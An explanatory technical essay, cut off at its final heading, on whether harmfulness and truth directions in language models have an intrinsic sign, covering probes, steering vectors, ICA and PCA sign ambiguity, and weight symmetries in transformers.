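# Do value-related directions in language models have an intrinsic orientation?

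## Directions, signs and three questions about orientation

Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often describe a concept such as harmfulness, truth or pleasantness as a direction in the space of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They refer to the "harmful" and "harmless" ends of a direction, or to pushing a model toward honesty. Some of this language describes the model, but some only reflects a choice the researcher made, much as mapmakers chose to put north at the top. The question of intrinsic orientation is which of these descriptions are true of the model itself and which are the researcher's convention.

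The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most work on it is recent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Early support for the idea came from word arithmetic. In language models from 2013, subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that a single vector leads from female words to male ones. Reversing the sign of every number in that vector gives one that leads from male words to female ones, and the arithmetic works equally well with either.

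### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. Its layers then change these lists based on the surrounding text. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) uses the word "bank" as an example. Every occurrence starts with the same list, but "bank" near "loan" and "bank" near "river" can end up with different ones. An activation is the list that the model holds at one layer for one token. It usually contains thousands of numbers, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Most of today's language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from one running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it.

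The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to take the average activation on examples that have a property and subtract the average on examples that lack it. This is called the difference in means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting vector can serve as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

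Steering uses a vector to change a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α is a number the researcher chooses. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the steering software *EasySteer*, give the usual interpretation that a positive α enhances the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Marks and Tegmark tried steering with truth on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They derived a vector from statements about cities and their negations, then added it while the model judged false claims about Spanish words. The effect was 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false claims true as confidently as it does true claims. Subtracting the vector while the model judged true claims had an effect of 0.97 on the matching scale for calling true claims false.

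All of these vectors start from labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each vector represents. In the usual design, a vector's weight in the sum is never negative.

### Four prompts on a plane

A hypothetical model has activations of only two numbers each, so they can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper. The model receives four prompts: A asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, B asks how to poison a well, C asks how to replace a lock, and D asks for a bread recipe. A researcher labels A and B harmful and C and D harmless.

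The harmful activations, (4, 1) and (6, 3), average to (5, 2). The harmless ones, (2, 1) and (0, −1), average to (1, 0). The difference in means is v = (5, 2) − (1, 0) = (4, 2). The threshold is the point halfway between the two averages, m = (3, 1). The score of an activation h is v · (h − m), which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and h − m. For A, this gives 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4.

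| Prompt | Activation | Label | Score with (4, 2) | Score with (−4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, picking a lock | (4, 1) | harmful | 4 | −4 |
| B, poisoning a well | (6, 3) | harmful | 16 | −16 |
| C, replacing a lock | (2, 1) | harmless | −4 | 4 |
| D, bread recipe | (0, −1) | harmless | −16 | 16 |

With (4, 2), a positive score means "harmful", and all four verdicts are right.

Suppose that a colleague wants to study harmlessness, using the same model, the same prompts and the same judgments about which prompts are harmful. The colleague makes "harmless" the positive class, so the subtraction runs the other way and gives (−4, −2). Every score changes sign, but a positive score now means "harmless", so all four prompts are still classified correctly. The two probes also agree on new prompts. An activation at (4, 2) scores 6 on the original probe, which means harmful, and −6 on the colleague's,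 which means not harmless. The probabilities agree too. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) gives prompt A a 98% chance of being harmful on the original probe and a 2% chance of being harmless on the colleague's.

In steering, no second change cancels the first. Adding (4, 2) to the bread recipe at (0, −1) moves it to (4, 1), where the lock-picking prompt sits. Adding (−4, −2) moves it to (−4, −3), farther from the harmful prompts than it started. The sign matters in practice because a safety monitor with the wrong sign passes dangerous prompts and flags innocent ones, and a steering vector with the wrong sign pushes the model toward the behaviour its makers meant to suppress.

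Published papers use both conventions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) subtracts the benign average from the harmful one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) counts "harmless" as the positive class, so its vector points the other way. Either choice is acceptable, but a reader who compares vectors across the two papers has to know about the difference, because it flips the sign of any correlation.

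The labels are not entirely arbitrary. They sort the prompts into groups and name one group as the positive class. Swapping the names changes neither the sorting nor where the well-poisoning prompt lies along the direction, which is a fact about the model. Once someone has specified which prompts are harmful, there is a definite answer as to which end they lie at. It is harder to say what difference remains between the ends when nobody has specified this.

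### Lines, rays and sign conventions

A line is a direction without a sign, so v and −v define the same line. A ray has a sign and consists of all positive multiples of v. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) notes that a one-dimensional subspace contains two rays. The label swap kept the line through (4, 2) the same but replaced one ray with the other.

Some operations depend only on the line a vector lies along. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a difference-in-means vector governs whether chat models refuse a request, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the experiment used this vector in two ways. The vector's sign and length both mattered when the experimenters added it to activations, but only its line mattered when they removed each activation's component along it. Removal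 turns h into h − (u · h)u, where u is the vector rescaled to length one. Replacing u with −u gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel, so a successful removal is evidence about the line but cannot show which end of it corresponds to refusal.

Theorists often require a ray. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded when switching it from 0 to 1, with everything else held fixed, always moves the representation by a positive multiple of the same vector. A model can fail this condition, since the moves could point in different directions. But people still choose which value of the concept to label 1, and swapping the labels reverses the ray.

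A sign convention is a rule for deciding which of v and −v to report. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the line along which data vary most but leaves the sign open, so software needs a rule to choose it. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, compared the rules in common software. Stata makes the entries of the vector add up to a positive number, Matlab makes the largest entry positive, and R by default makes the first entry nonnegative, so in R the order of the columns can decide the sign. Lau reanalysed a trial of cash transfers in Ghana, where the original researchers had used principal component analysis to combine six measures of social distancing into one index. The transfers appeared to increase or reduce distancing depending on which measure came first, and every effect was significant at the 1% level.

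Language-model researchers usually choose a direction's sign using labels. Xu and colleagues check whether the positive examples score higher on average than the negative ones, and reverse the vector if they do not. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same correction for a vector meant to point from slow thinking to fast. Llorente-Saguer corrects the sign at the scoring stage, for directions found without labels, by reversing it if the AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) is below one half. This is sensible practice, but because the labels determine the sign of the finished vector, that sign is no evidence of an orientation in the model.

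### What would make an orientation intrinsic

The line through v and −v has an intrinsic orientation if facts about the model and a specified dataset distinguish v from −v without relying on the analyst's labels or coordinates.

The four prompts, as they stand, fail this test. If we erase the labels and rotate the sheet half a turn about (3, 1), A lands on C, B lands on D, and the picture looks the same as before. Any rule that picked one end before the turn would pick the opposite end after it.

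If the well-poisoning prompt moves from (6, 3) to (8, 4), the difference in means becomes (5, 2.5), which lies on the same line. On the old scores, the four prompts are now at −16, −4, 4 and 26. The outermost prompt is 22 from its nearest neighbour at one end and 12 at the other. "The end with the more isolated prompt" therefore picks out one ray, and it picks the same one whichever class is positive. Reversing both axes changes the sign of the vector's numbers, but the well-poisoning prompt, B, is still the isolated one. The line therefore has an intrinsic orientation relative to these four prompts, though a fifth prompt could remove it, and the rule does not refer to harm. The same principle applies to larger datasets. Hallin, Nordhausen and Radojicic (2026) explain in *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* that the spread of the data can favour one half of a line over the other only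 where the distribution is lopsided.

The clause about coordinates needs extra care in a real network, because engineers can often change the weights without changing the output for any input. Such a change is called a reparametrisation. Yao and colleagues conclude that if a reparametrisation alters some quantity measured inside the network, the quantity belongs to that particular setting of the weights and not to the function that the model computes. The same would be true of an orientation that came and went with a reparametrisation. The clause about data matters too, since Lee and colleagues argue that claims about directions are well defined only for a given model, place inside it, definition of the feature and dataset.

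### The three questions

**Is the line fixed?** A value might correspond to one line in activation space or to many equally good ones. For harmfulness, the line depends on how the activations are summarized. Llorente-Saguer took activations from the same layer of four chat models in two ways, once from the last token alone and once by keeping the largest value each coordinate reached across the prompt. The two harm lines were about 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other kind of activation, with AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a line is the only one for harmfulness. Theory also gives reason for caution, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular unless their lengths are also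 restricted.

**Can anyone tell the two ends apart without labels?** A fixed line is not enough, because its ends may be identical, like those of the dowel. A nail's head and point differ whether or not anyone has named them. Marks and Tegmark found two datasets whose true and false statements separate along the same line in LLaMA-2-13B, but in opposite directions. One dataset has statements of the form "x is larger than y", and the other has statements of the form "x is smaller than y". One plausible explanation is a feature that tracks whether the first number is larger, which goes with truth in the first dataset and falsehood in the second. In the bigger LLaMA-2-70B, both datasets separate in the same direction. A researcher who had only the smaller model could find the line, but neither end would correspond to truth in both datasets.

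**Does anything in the model make one end the good one?** The nail has two distinguishable ends, but neither is better for the nail. By contrast, a hungry dog in a hallway with a full bowl at one end and a closed door at the other will head for the bowl wherever its owner releases it. The bowl's end is better for the dog because of how the dog works, regardless of how we label the ends. In a language model, the isolated prompt from the earlier example would be like the head of the nail, since it distinguishes the ends without showing that either is better. Behaviour is harder to classify. A model that refuses at one end of a harmfulness line and helps at the other treats the ends differently, but a lock also opens for one key and not another, and nobody infers that the first key is good for the lock. A yes would require something in the model that plays the role of the dog's hunger, and the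 obvious place to look for it is training by reward.

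## What independent component analysis can and cannot fix

In the four-prompt example, both the line and its sign came from the researcher's labels. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for finding lines without labels, and mathematicians have worked out how much it can recover. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes its best-known use, the cocktail party problem. Several people talk at once, and each microphone in the room records a different mixture of their voices. The task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. In a language model, the recordings would be the numbers in an activation, and the voices would be concepts that vary from text to text.

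### The linear model and Comon's theorem

ICA starts from the equation x = As, where x is a list of numbers and s is a list of hidden quantities, called sources, that vary independently of one another. A is a fixed table of numbers called the mixing matrix, and each of its columns is the vector along which one source moves the data. With two sources, x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the columns of A. The analyst sees only x, in many examples.

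Suppose a₁ = (2, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1). The source s₁ equals 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9, so it behaves like a rare property, such as harmfulness when one text in ten is harmful. The source s₂ equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both sources have mean 0 and variance 1, and together they produce four possible activations.

| s₁ | s₂ | Activation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
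| 3 | 1 | (7, 2) | 5% |
| 3 | −1 | (5, 4) | 5% |
| −1/3 | 1 | (1/3, −4/3) | 45% |
| −1/3 | −1 | (−5/3, 2/3) | 45% |

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes some ambiguities built into the model. The analyst can list the sources in any order, shift a source by a constant and absorb the shift into an offset, or double a column of A while halving its source, all without changing x.

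The central theorem, from Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), is that the order and scale of A's columns are usually the only ambiguities. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states it this way: if A is square and invertible and no source is constant, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (has values that follow a bell curve).

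Independent component analysis cannot separate two Gaussian sources because, at equal variance, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show this from the formula for the cloud's density, which depends only on distance from the centre. If the mixing matrix A is a rotation, it drops out of the formula, so no amount of data can reveal it.

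Non-Gaussian sources can be distinguished from their mixtures. In the 1950s Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent sources are independent of each other, every source that contributes to both sums must be Gaussian. The sources in the table illustrate this. Their sum s₁ + s₂ and difference s₁ − s₂ are uncorrelated but not independent, because a sum of 4 is possible only when s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, which forces the difference to be 2. A test for independence would therefore reject the sum and difference as the sources. Only the lines through (2, 1) and (1, −1) pass the test.

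So ICA can determine a line without labels if its assumptions hold. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem to concept directions inside neural networks and warned that real concepts are often dependent. Their example is an image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Harmfulness is probably dependent on other concepts too, since harmful requests tend to share topics and phrasing.

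Language models may also represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, but the mixing matrix can still be identifiable. Wang and Seigal proved that with 1,000 observed numbers, this holds for almost any mixing matrix with up to 499,500 columns, although the analyst can no longer work out the value of every source for each text. Their result assumes that no two columns lie on the same line, so it doesn't cover separate "harmful" and "harmless" sources that point in opposite directions.

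### Where the sign escapes

The usual way to fix the scale is to require every source to have variance 1. Multiplying a source by c multiplies its variance by c², so c can only be 1 or −1, which leaves the sign of each source undetermined.

Independent component analysis cannot determine the sign, because as = (−a)(−s). In the table, a text with s₁ = 3 receives a contribution of 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). If the analyst reverses both the column and the source, the contribution is −3 × (−2, −1), which is also (6, 3). The reversed source is just as independent of s₂ as the original, because −s₁ and s₁ contain the same information.

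FastICA, the standard algorithm, also cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite. It searches for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible, and it usually measures this with the function log cosh, which has the same value at y and −y. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies an improved version to language models, but even that version's strictest stopping rule requires only that each component be stable up to sign.

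### When the two ends differ

The two ends of a source can differ even though independent component analysis leaves its sign arbitrary. For example, −s₁ equals −3 one time in ten and 1/3 the rest of the time, which is a different distribution from that of s₁. The source s₂ has the same distribution as −s₂, so its values don't distinguish one end from the other.

Suppose the analyst knows in advance how each source is distributed. Reversing a₂ leaves the four predicted activations and their probabilities unchanged, so the analyst still cannot determine its sign. Reversing a₁ would put the rare activations at (−5, −4) and (−7, −2), but the table has no activations there. The analyst can therefore reject (−2, −1) for a₁ and keep (2, 1).

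Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, state the general result for sources that all share one known distribution:

- If the distribution is Gaussian, the data determine only the product of A and its transpose, which leaves every rotation open.
- If it is symmetric but not Gaussian, the data determine the columns of A up to order and sign.
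- If it is asymmetric, the data determine the columns up to order alone.

Knowing the distribution is essential, because an analyst who knows only that the sources are independent can fit the data equally well with s₁ and (2, 1) or with −s₁ and (−2, −1). But both fits put the rare activations at the same end of the line, so the line has an intrinsic orientation relative to these data. Only the choice to label the rare end positive or negative is a convention.

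The most common measure of lopsidedness is skewness, which for a source with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its cube. Skewness is 0.1 × 27 − 0.9 × 1/27, or about 2.67, for s₁ and 0 for s₂. Cubing preserves a minus sign, so flipping the sign of a source also flips the sign of its skewness, but leaves its squares and fourth powers unchanged.

Wang and Seigal give a formula that connects these averages to the columns of A. In the example, the average cube of the activation's first number is 2.67 × 2³ + 0 × 1³, or about 21.3. A first column of (−2, −1) would give the same average only if the first source's skewness were −2.67.

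A source can have zero skewness even when its two ends differ. For example, a source that equals −2 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.1 has an average of 0 and an average cube of 0, but its most extreme value is positive. Forré gives a complete test based on the characteristic function of a variable X, which is the average of e^(itX) for each number t. This function is real for every t exactly when X and −X have the same distribution. The characteristic function of s₂ is cos t, which is real, but that of s₁ has an imaginary part, 0.1 sin 3t − 0.9 sin(t/3), which is about −0.28 at t = 1.

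In practice, the analyst estimates skewness from a finite sample. For roughly bell-shaped data the standard error is about √(6/n), or 0.08 for 1,000 texts, so a measured skewness of 0.03 is no reason to prefer either end of the line. The line itself can also be hard to identify when the data are nearly Gaussian. Sokol and colleagues studied sources whose departure from a Gaussian shrinks as the sample grows. Their results suggest that when it shrinks faster than 1/√n, the analyst can no longer identify the columns of A from the data.

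### Skewness as a sign rule

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran ICA on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older language software assigned to words. They analyzed English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese separately, using 50,000 words per language and 300 numbers per word. The sign of each axis was arbitrary, so they flipped any axis with negative skewness.

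They then used translation pairs to match axes between languages, starting with the pairs of axes that had the highest correlations. The matched axes included those for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. This is good evidence for the sign rule as well as for the lines. If the rule had made the ship end positive in English and the opposite end positive in Spanish, the two axes would have correlated negatively and would not have been matched.

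The ICA axes also worked equally well after a change of coordinates. In a test of translation from English, they led to the right word 19% of the time, compared with 1% for axes from principal component analysis and 85% for a method fitted to translation pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues then randomly rotated and rescaled each language's embeddings. ICA still scored 19%, while a method that could only rotate one language onto another fell from 85% to 19%.

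None of the five named axes concerns good and bad or has two meaningful poles. An axis for ships has ship words far out at one end and nearly all other words close to zero. Skewness works well as a rule here because it identifies the end with the ship words.

Liu and Han ran ICA on a million activations from each of three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They left the signs as the algorithm returned them and allowed each side of a component its own label. One component responds to the word "after". It scored −22.7 at that word in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, and 1.5 when "through" replaced it. Another component responds to the language of video games and scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon. The signs of these scores are arbitrary, but each component has a clear active side. Annotators examined the side with the strongest score in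 a random sample of 150 components and gave high-confidence labels to 127 of the components.

Both ends of a direction can also be meaningful. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks a neuron's weights into parts and sorts the parts by the sign of their skewness. For one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", while negative activation promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". The two ends are easy to tell apart, but they are not opposites, and neither is better.

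### Harmful texts, rare and common

Suppose an axis places every harmful text at one point and every harmless text at another. If p is the share of harmful texts, the skewness in the harmful direction is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of harmful texts | Skewness toward the harmful end | End that the rule makes positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.85 | harmful |
| 10% | 2.67 | harmful |
| 50% | 0 | neither |
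| 90% | −2.67 | harmless |

When 10% of the texts in the sample are harmful, the standardised scores equal the values of s₁. At 90%, the rule selects the opposite ray, although the model and each text's activation are unchanged. At 50%, the balance that experimenters often choose, the rule selects neither ray. In this idealised case, skewness indicates which end is rarer, and that is the harmful end only when harmful texts are a minority of the sample.

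Real scores vary within each group, which complicates this picture. Suppose harmful texts make up a share p of the total and score δ higher on average than harmless ones, and each group is symmetric around its own average, with variances σ₁² for harmful texts and σ₀² for harmless ones. The skewness then has the same sign as (1 − 2p)δ² + 3(σ₁² − σ₀²). If the variances are equal, the rarer group's end is positive. If the harmful scores' variance is larger by more than δ²/3, the harmful end is positive whatever the value of p. For example, with δ = 4 and variances of 7 and 1, the expression is close to 34 when hardly any texts are harmful and still above 2 when nearly all are.

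An orientation of this kind is more robust, because collecting more harmful texts cannot reverse it. It still depends on which kinds of harmful and harmless text are in the sample, and it indicates which group is more varied. Harmful texts might be more varied because there are many ways to do harm, or less varied because the sample repeats a few stock requests.

The rare end of a direction is not necessarily the bad one. Great kindness may be as unusual as great cruelty, and polite posts are rare on a forum full of insults. A model's training text is arguably a natural sample to use, since it shaped the model, but using it would settle only which end is rare.

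### Principal components have the same freedom

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives even less information about sign than ICA does, because it uses only variances and correlations, and the variance along v equals the variance along −v. Leemann and colleagues prove that when concepts are uncorrelated, lie at right angles and have unequal variances, PCA recovers each concept's direction only up to sign.

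This is why the software rules that Lau compared can disagree. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four components. When they applied PCA to photographs of faces, some components came out as photographic negatives on one run and not on another. They concluded that "mathematics cannot guide the choice of the sign".

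Their remedy was to point each component the way most of the data point. They take the dot product of the component with each data vector, square it, restore its sign and add up the results. But researchers usually subtract the average from activations before PCA, which makes the rule behave much like skewness. For s₁ the total per observation is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.8, which favours the rare end. For s₂ it is 0, so the sign is arbitrary. The rule therefore depends on the mix of texts in the same way.

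Recent work on language either uses labels to set a direction's sign or ignores the sign. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) picks the principal component that best separates two languages and orients it so that a positive score means the target language. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) reports similarities between directions without their signs, because the sign of each fit has no psychological meaning.

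The second paper also examines a value-related direction, the first principal component of its English word embeddings, which partly tracks valence, or pleasantness. One end has words such as "insolent", "sanctimonious" and "ungrateful", while the other has technical and business vocabulary rather than words for kindness. Calling the ends "bad" and "good" would misdescribe the technical end whichever sign the software returned. The same caution applies to principal components of emotion vectors.

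### When the mixing is nonlinear

Everything so far assumes that each source moves the data along a straight line. If the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, x = f(s), independence is no longer enough to identify even the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999 for observations drawn independently from one distribution.

Suppose, for example, that we replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The weight percentile carries no information about height, so the two new numbers are independent. Starting with weight instead would give a different independent pair. The same method works for any two continuous measurements. If independence were the only test, any observed variable could therefore count as one of the hidden sources, a case that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*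 (2018) calls absurd.

The sign rule also fails when the mixing function is nonlinear. We can replace each value of a source that has a lopsided distribution with the value at the mirror-image percentile, so that the 10th percentile trades places with the 90th. The new source has exactly the same distribution and is just as independent of the others, but its high and low ends are swapped. A linear mixing function could not produce the same data from the new source, but a nonlinear one can, so even complete knowledge of an asymmetric distribution does not determine the sign. The swap is a special case of a construction that Gresele and colleagues describe, which converts the sources to Gaussians, rotates or reflects them, and converts them back. In this case, the reflection reverses one source and leaves the others unchanged.

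A language model computes its activations from text through many nonlinear steps, so ICA can find concepts in them only if the model represents those concepts along straight lines, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes. Theorists have also found ways to identify sources under nonlinear mixing, mostly by adding information such as the time of each observation or a class label. Even these methods aim to recover each source only up to an invertible function, which could swap its two ends. A harmfulness label can settle which end is harmful, but that answer comes from the person who supplied the labels.

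## Which signs a network's symmetries leave free

Independent component analysis uses only a model's activations. The weights provide further evidence about orientation because they determine what the model does with each activation, and the two ends of a direction may lead to different outputs even if they look alike in the activations. But the weights have sign ambiguities too, because some reparametrisations (changes of weights that preserve every output) only reverse signs.

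### One hidden unit

A hidden unit is a number that a network computes on the way from input to output. The formula y = u·tanh(wx) describes a network with one input x, one hidden unit tanh(wx) and two weights, w and u. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its result. With w = 2 and u = 3, an input of 1 gives a hidden value of about 0.96 and an output of about 2.89. With w = −2 and u = −3, the hidden value is about −0.96, but the output is still about 2.89. The minus signs cancel for every input, so nobody could tell the two networks apart by their inputs and outputs alone.

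Reparametrisations are also called symmetries of the network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common components. For example, hidden units of the same kind can be reordered as long as each keeps its own weights. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units.

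A ReLU unit has different symmetries. It computes max(0, wx), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the result is then multiplied by an outgoing weight u. With w = 2 and u = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Doubling w and halving u leaves the output at 6, and so does multiplying w and dividing u by any other positive number. Reversing the signs of both weights changes the output to 0, because max(0, −2) is 0. No change of weights can make the unit active for inputs where it was previously zero while keeping the output the same.

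Llama, Qwen and many other current models use gated units, which multiply two numbers. One number comes from the gate, a curve similar to ReLU, and the other is a plain weighted sum. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that flipping the signs of both the weighted sum and the unit's output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A positive value in a gated unit therefore has no fixed meaning, although the gate still opens for the same inputs.

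### Flipping the residual stream

Signs can cancel in the same way in a transformer's residual stream. If a stream holds only two numbers, (3, 1), reversing the sign of the second gives (3, −1). To make this change everywhere, the second number in each token's starting list must also change sign. A layer that read the original stream with weights (5, 2) got 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17. Its weights must become (5, −2), which gives 5 × 3 + (−2) × (−1) = 17, so everything the layer computes from that number stays the same. The weights that produce the second number of the layer's output must also change sign, so that the output can be added correctly to the reversed stream. The final step, which turns the stream into scores for possible next tokens, reads it with weights adjusted in the same way and gets the same scores.

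The remaining obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the activation before each layer uses it. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The root mean square is √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.24, for both (3, 1) and (3, −1), because squaring removes the sign. Each gain multiplies a single coordinate, so reversing that coordinate's sign only reverses the sign of the result. RMSNorm therefore preserves the flip. This holds for each coordinate separately, so a model with 4,096 coordinates has 2^4096 equivalent sign patterns.

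LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. The average of (3, 1) is 2, which leaves (1, −1). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate gives (3, −1), whose average is 1, and subtracting it leaves (2, −2) instead of the (1, 1) that the symmetry requires. Flipping both signs does work, because (−3, −1) has an average of −2, and subtracting it leaves (−1, 1), the opposite of the original result. LayerNorm also adds a learned offset, whose sign has to flip as well.

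Sweeney's theorem covers the general case. The coordinates of an RMSNorm transformer can be reordered, and any of their signs flipped, without changing the output. LayerNorm transformers also allow any reordering, but their signs can only be flipped all at once. Sweeney tested random changes of these kinds on seven models, and no output score moved by more than about 0.0001, the size of a rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved a score by more than 100.

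### When rotations become possible

Not every rotation is a symmetry, because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Its other step, dividing by a quantity that depends only on the activation's length, is compatible with any rotation, since rotation preserves length. If the first coordinate has a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 1, then after a 45° rotation the same stretching has to mix the two coordinates, which separate gains cannot do. Two coordinates can rotate into each other only if their gains are equal in every normalisation layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models and found none.

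Engineers can remove the obstacle by multiplying the gains into the weights that read the stream next. *ARO*, a paper on training methods by Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), restates the theorem that applying the same rotation to every matrix that touches the residual stream then preserves the model's function. Gong and colleagues tested the conditions on a small untrained transformer. A shared rotation caused essentially no change in its predictions, and replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm caused a slight change. Giving each matrix its own random rotation caused a much larger change.

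Attention has further symmetries. An attention head sets how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of two short vectors, a query and a key. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that rotating both vectors together leaves this product unchanged. The rotation affects any direction a researcher finds among a head's queries, but it leaves the residual stream unchanged.

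Even the most restrictive of these architectures allows flipping the signs of all coordinates at once, which reverses every vector in the residual stream. This does not by itself show that every orientation is a convention.

### How a concept's vector changes with the weights

The four prompts from the first section show why this conclusion does not follow. Their difference in means, (4, 2), pointed toward the harmful prompts. If we flip the sign of the first coordinate throughout the model, the activations become (−4, 1) and (−6, 3) for the harmful prompts and (−2, 1) and (0, −1) for the harmless ones. The difference in means becomes (−4, 2), and the midpoint becomes (−3, 1). The well-poisoning prompt is now at (−3, 2) relative to the midpoint, so it scores (−4) × (−3) + 2 × 2 = 16, as before. The other three scores are also unchanged. Adding the new vector to the bread recipe still moves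 it to the position of the lock-picking prompt.

A researcher who kept using (4, 2) would get all four verdicts wrong, because the old vector no longer matches the model. If we reverse both coordinates instead, the harmful direction becomes (−4, −2), which pointed toward harmlessness in the original model. We therefore cannot tell from a vector's numbers whether it points toward harm or harmlessness without knowing the model's weights.

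*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists the dot products between activations among the quantities that no rotation or reflection changes. The activations for the two harmful prompts have a dot product of 4 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 27 before the flip and (−4) × (−6) + 1 × 3 = 27 after it.

Sweeney's experiments show how much error comes from ignoring sign flips. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Sweeney applied a known random reordering and random sign flips to the coordinates, then tried to match the old and new coordinates from activations alone. An algorithm that looked for the highest correlations matched only 49.4% to 49.9% of coordinates correctly, because about half had been flipped and a flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner. When the algorithm used the absolute value of each correlation and determined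 the signs afterwards, it matched 100% correctly.

Anything researchers carry from one version of a model to another needs the same care. Sweeney took an add-on that teaches Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify sentiment and moved it to a copy of the model with reordered weights and flipped signs. Accuracy was 94.5% in the original and 94.4% in the copy when the add-on was changed to match. When the add-on was reordered correctly but had the wrong signs, accuracy was 52.3%, no better than the model without it.

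Steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal behaved the same way in TinyLlama-1.1B. After Sweeney transformed each vector along with the weights, its effect stayed within 0.0001 of the original, even though its ten largest coordinates were almost never the same ten as before. These results confirm that the algebra holds in working software. We were unlikely to learn anything from them about sentiment or refusal, because both versions of the model compute the same function.

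The rule also covers changes that both rotate and stretch the space. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that if the weights absorb an invertible change of coordinates A, steering with Av produces the same next activation that steering with v did before.

They also describe a freedom that doesn't require changing the weights. If a direction has no effect on the later layers, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output. In Llama-3.1-8B they compared two vectors for sentiment, a difference in means and a first principal component, which were about 123° apart. The sentiment scores of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This doesn't establish that a vector's sign hardly matters, because the comparison was between two steered versions of the model, and the gap would also be small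 if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

### A stricter test

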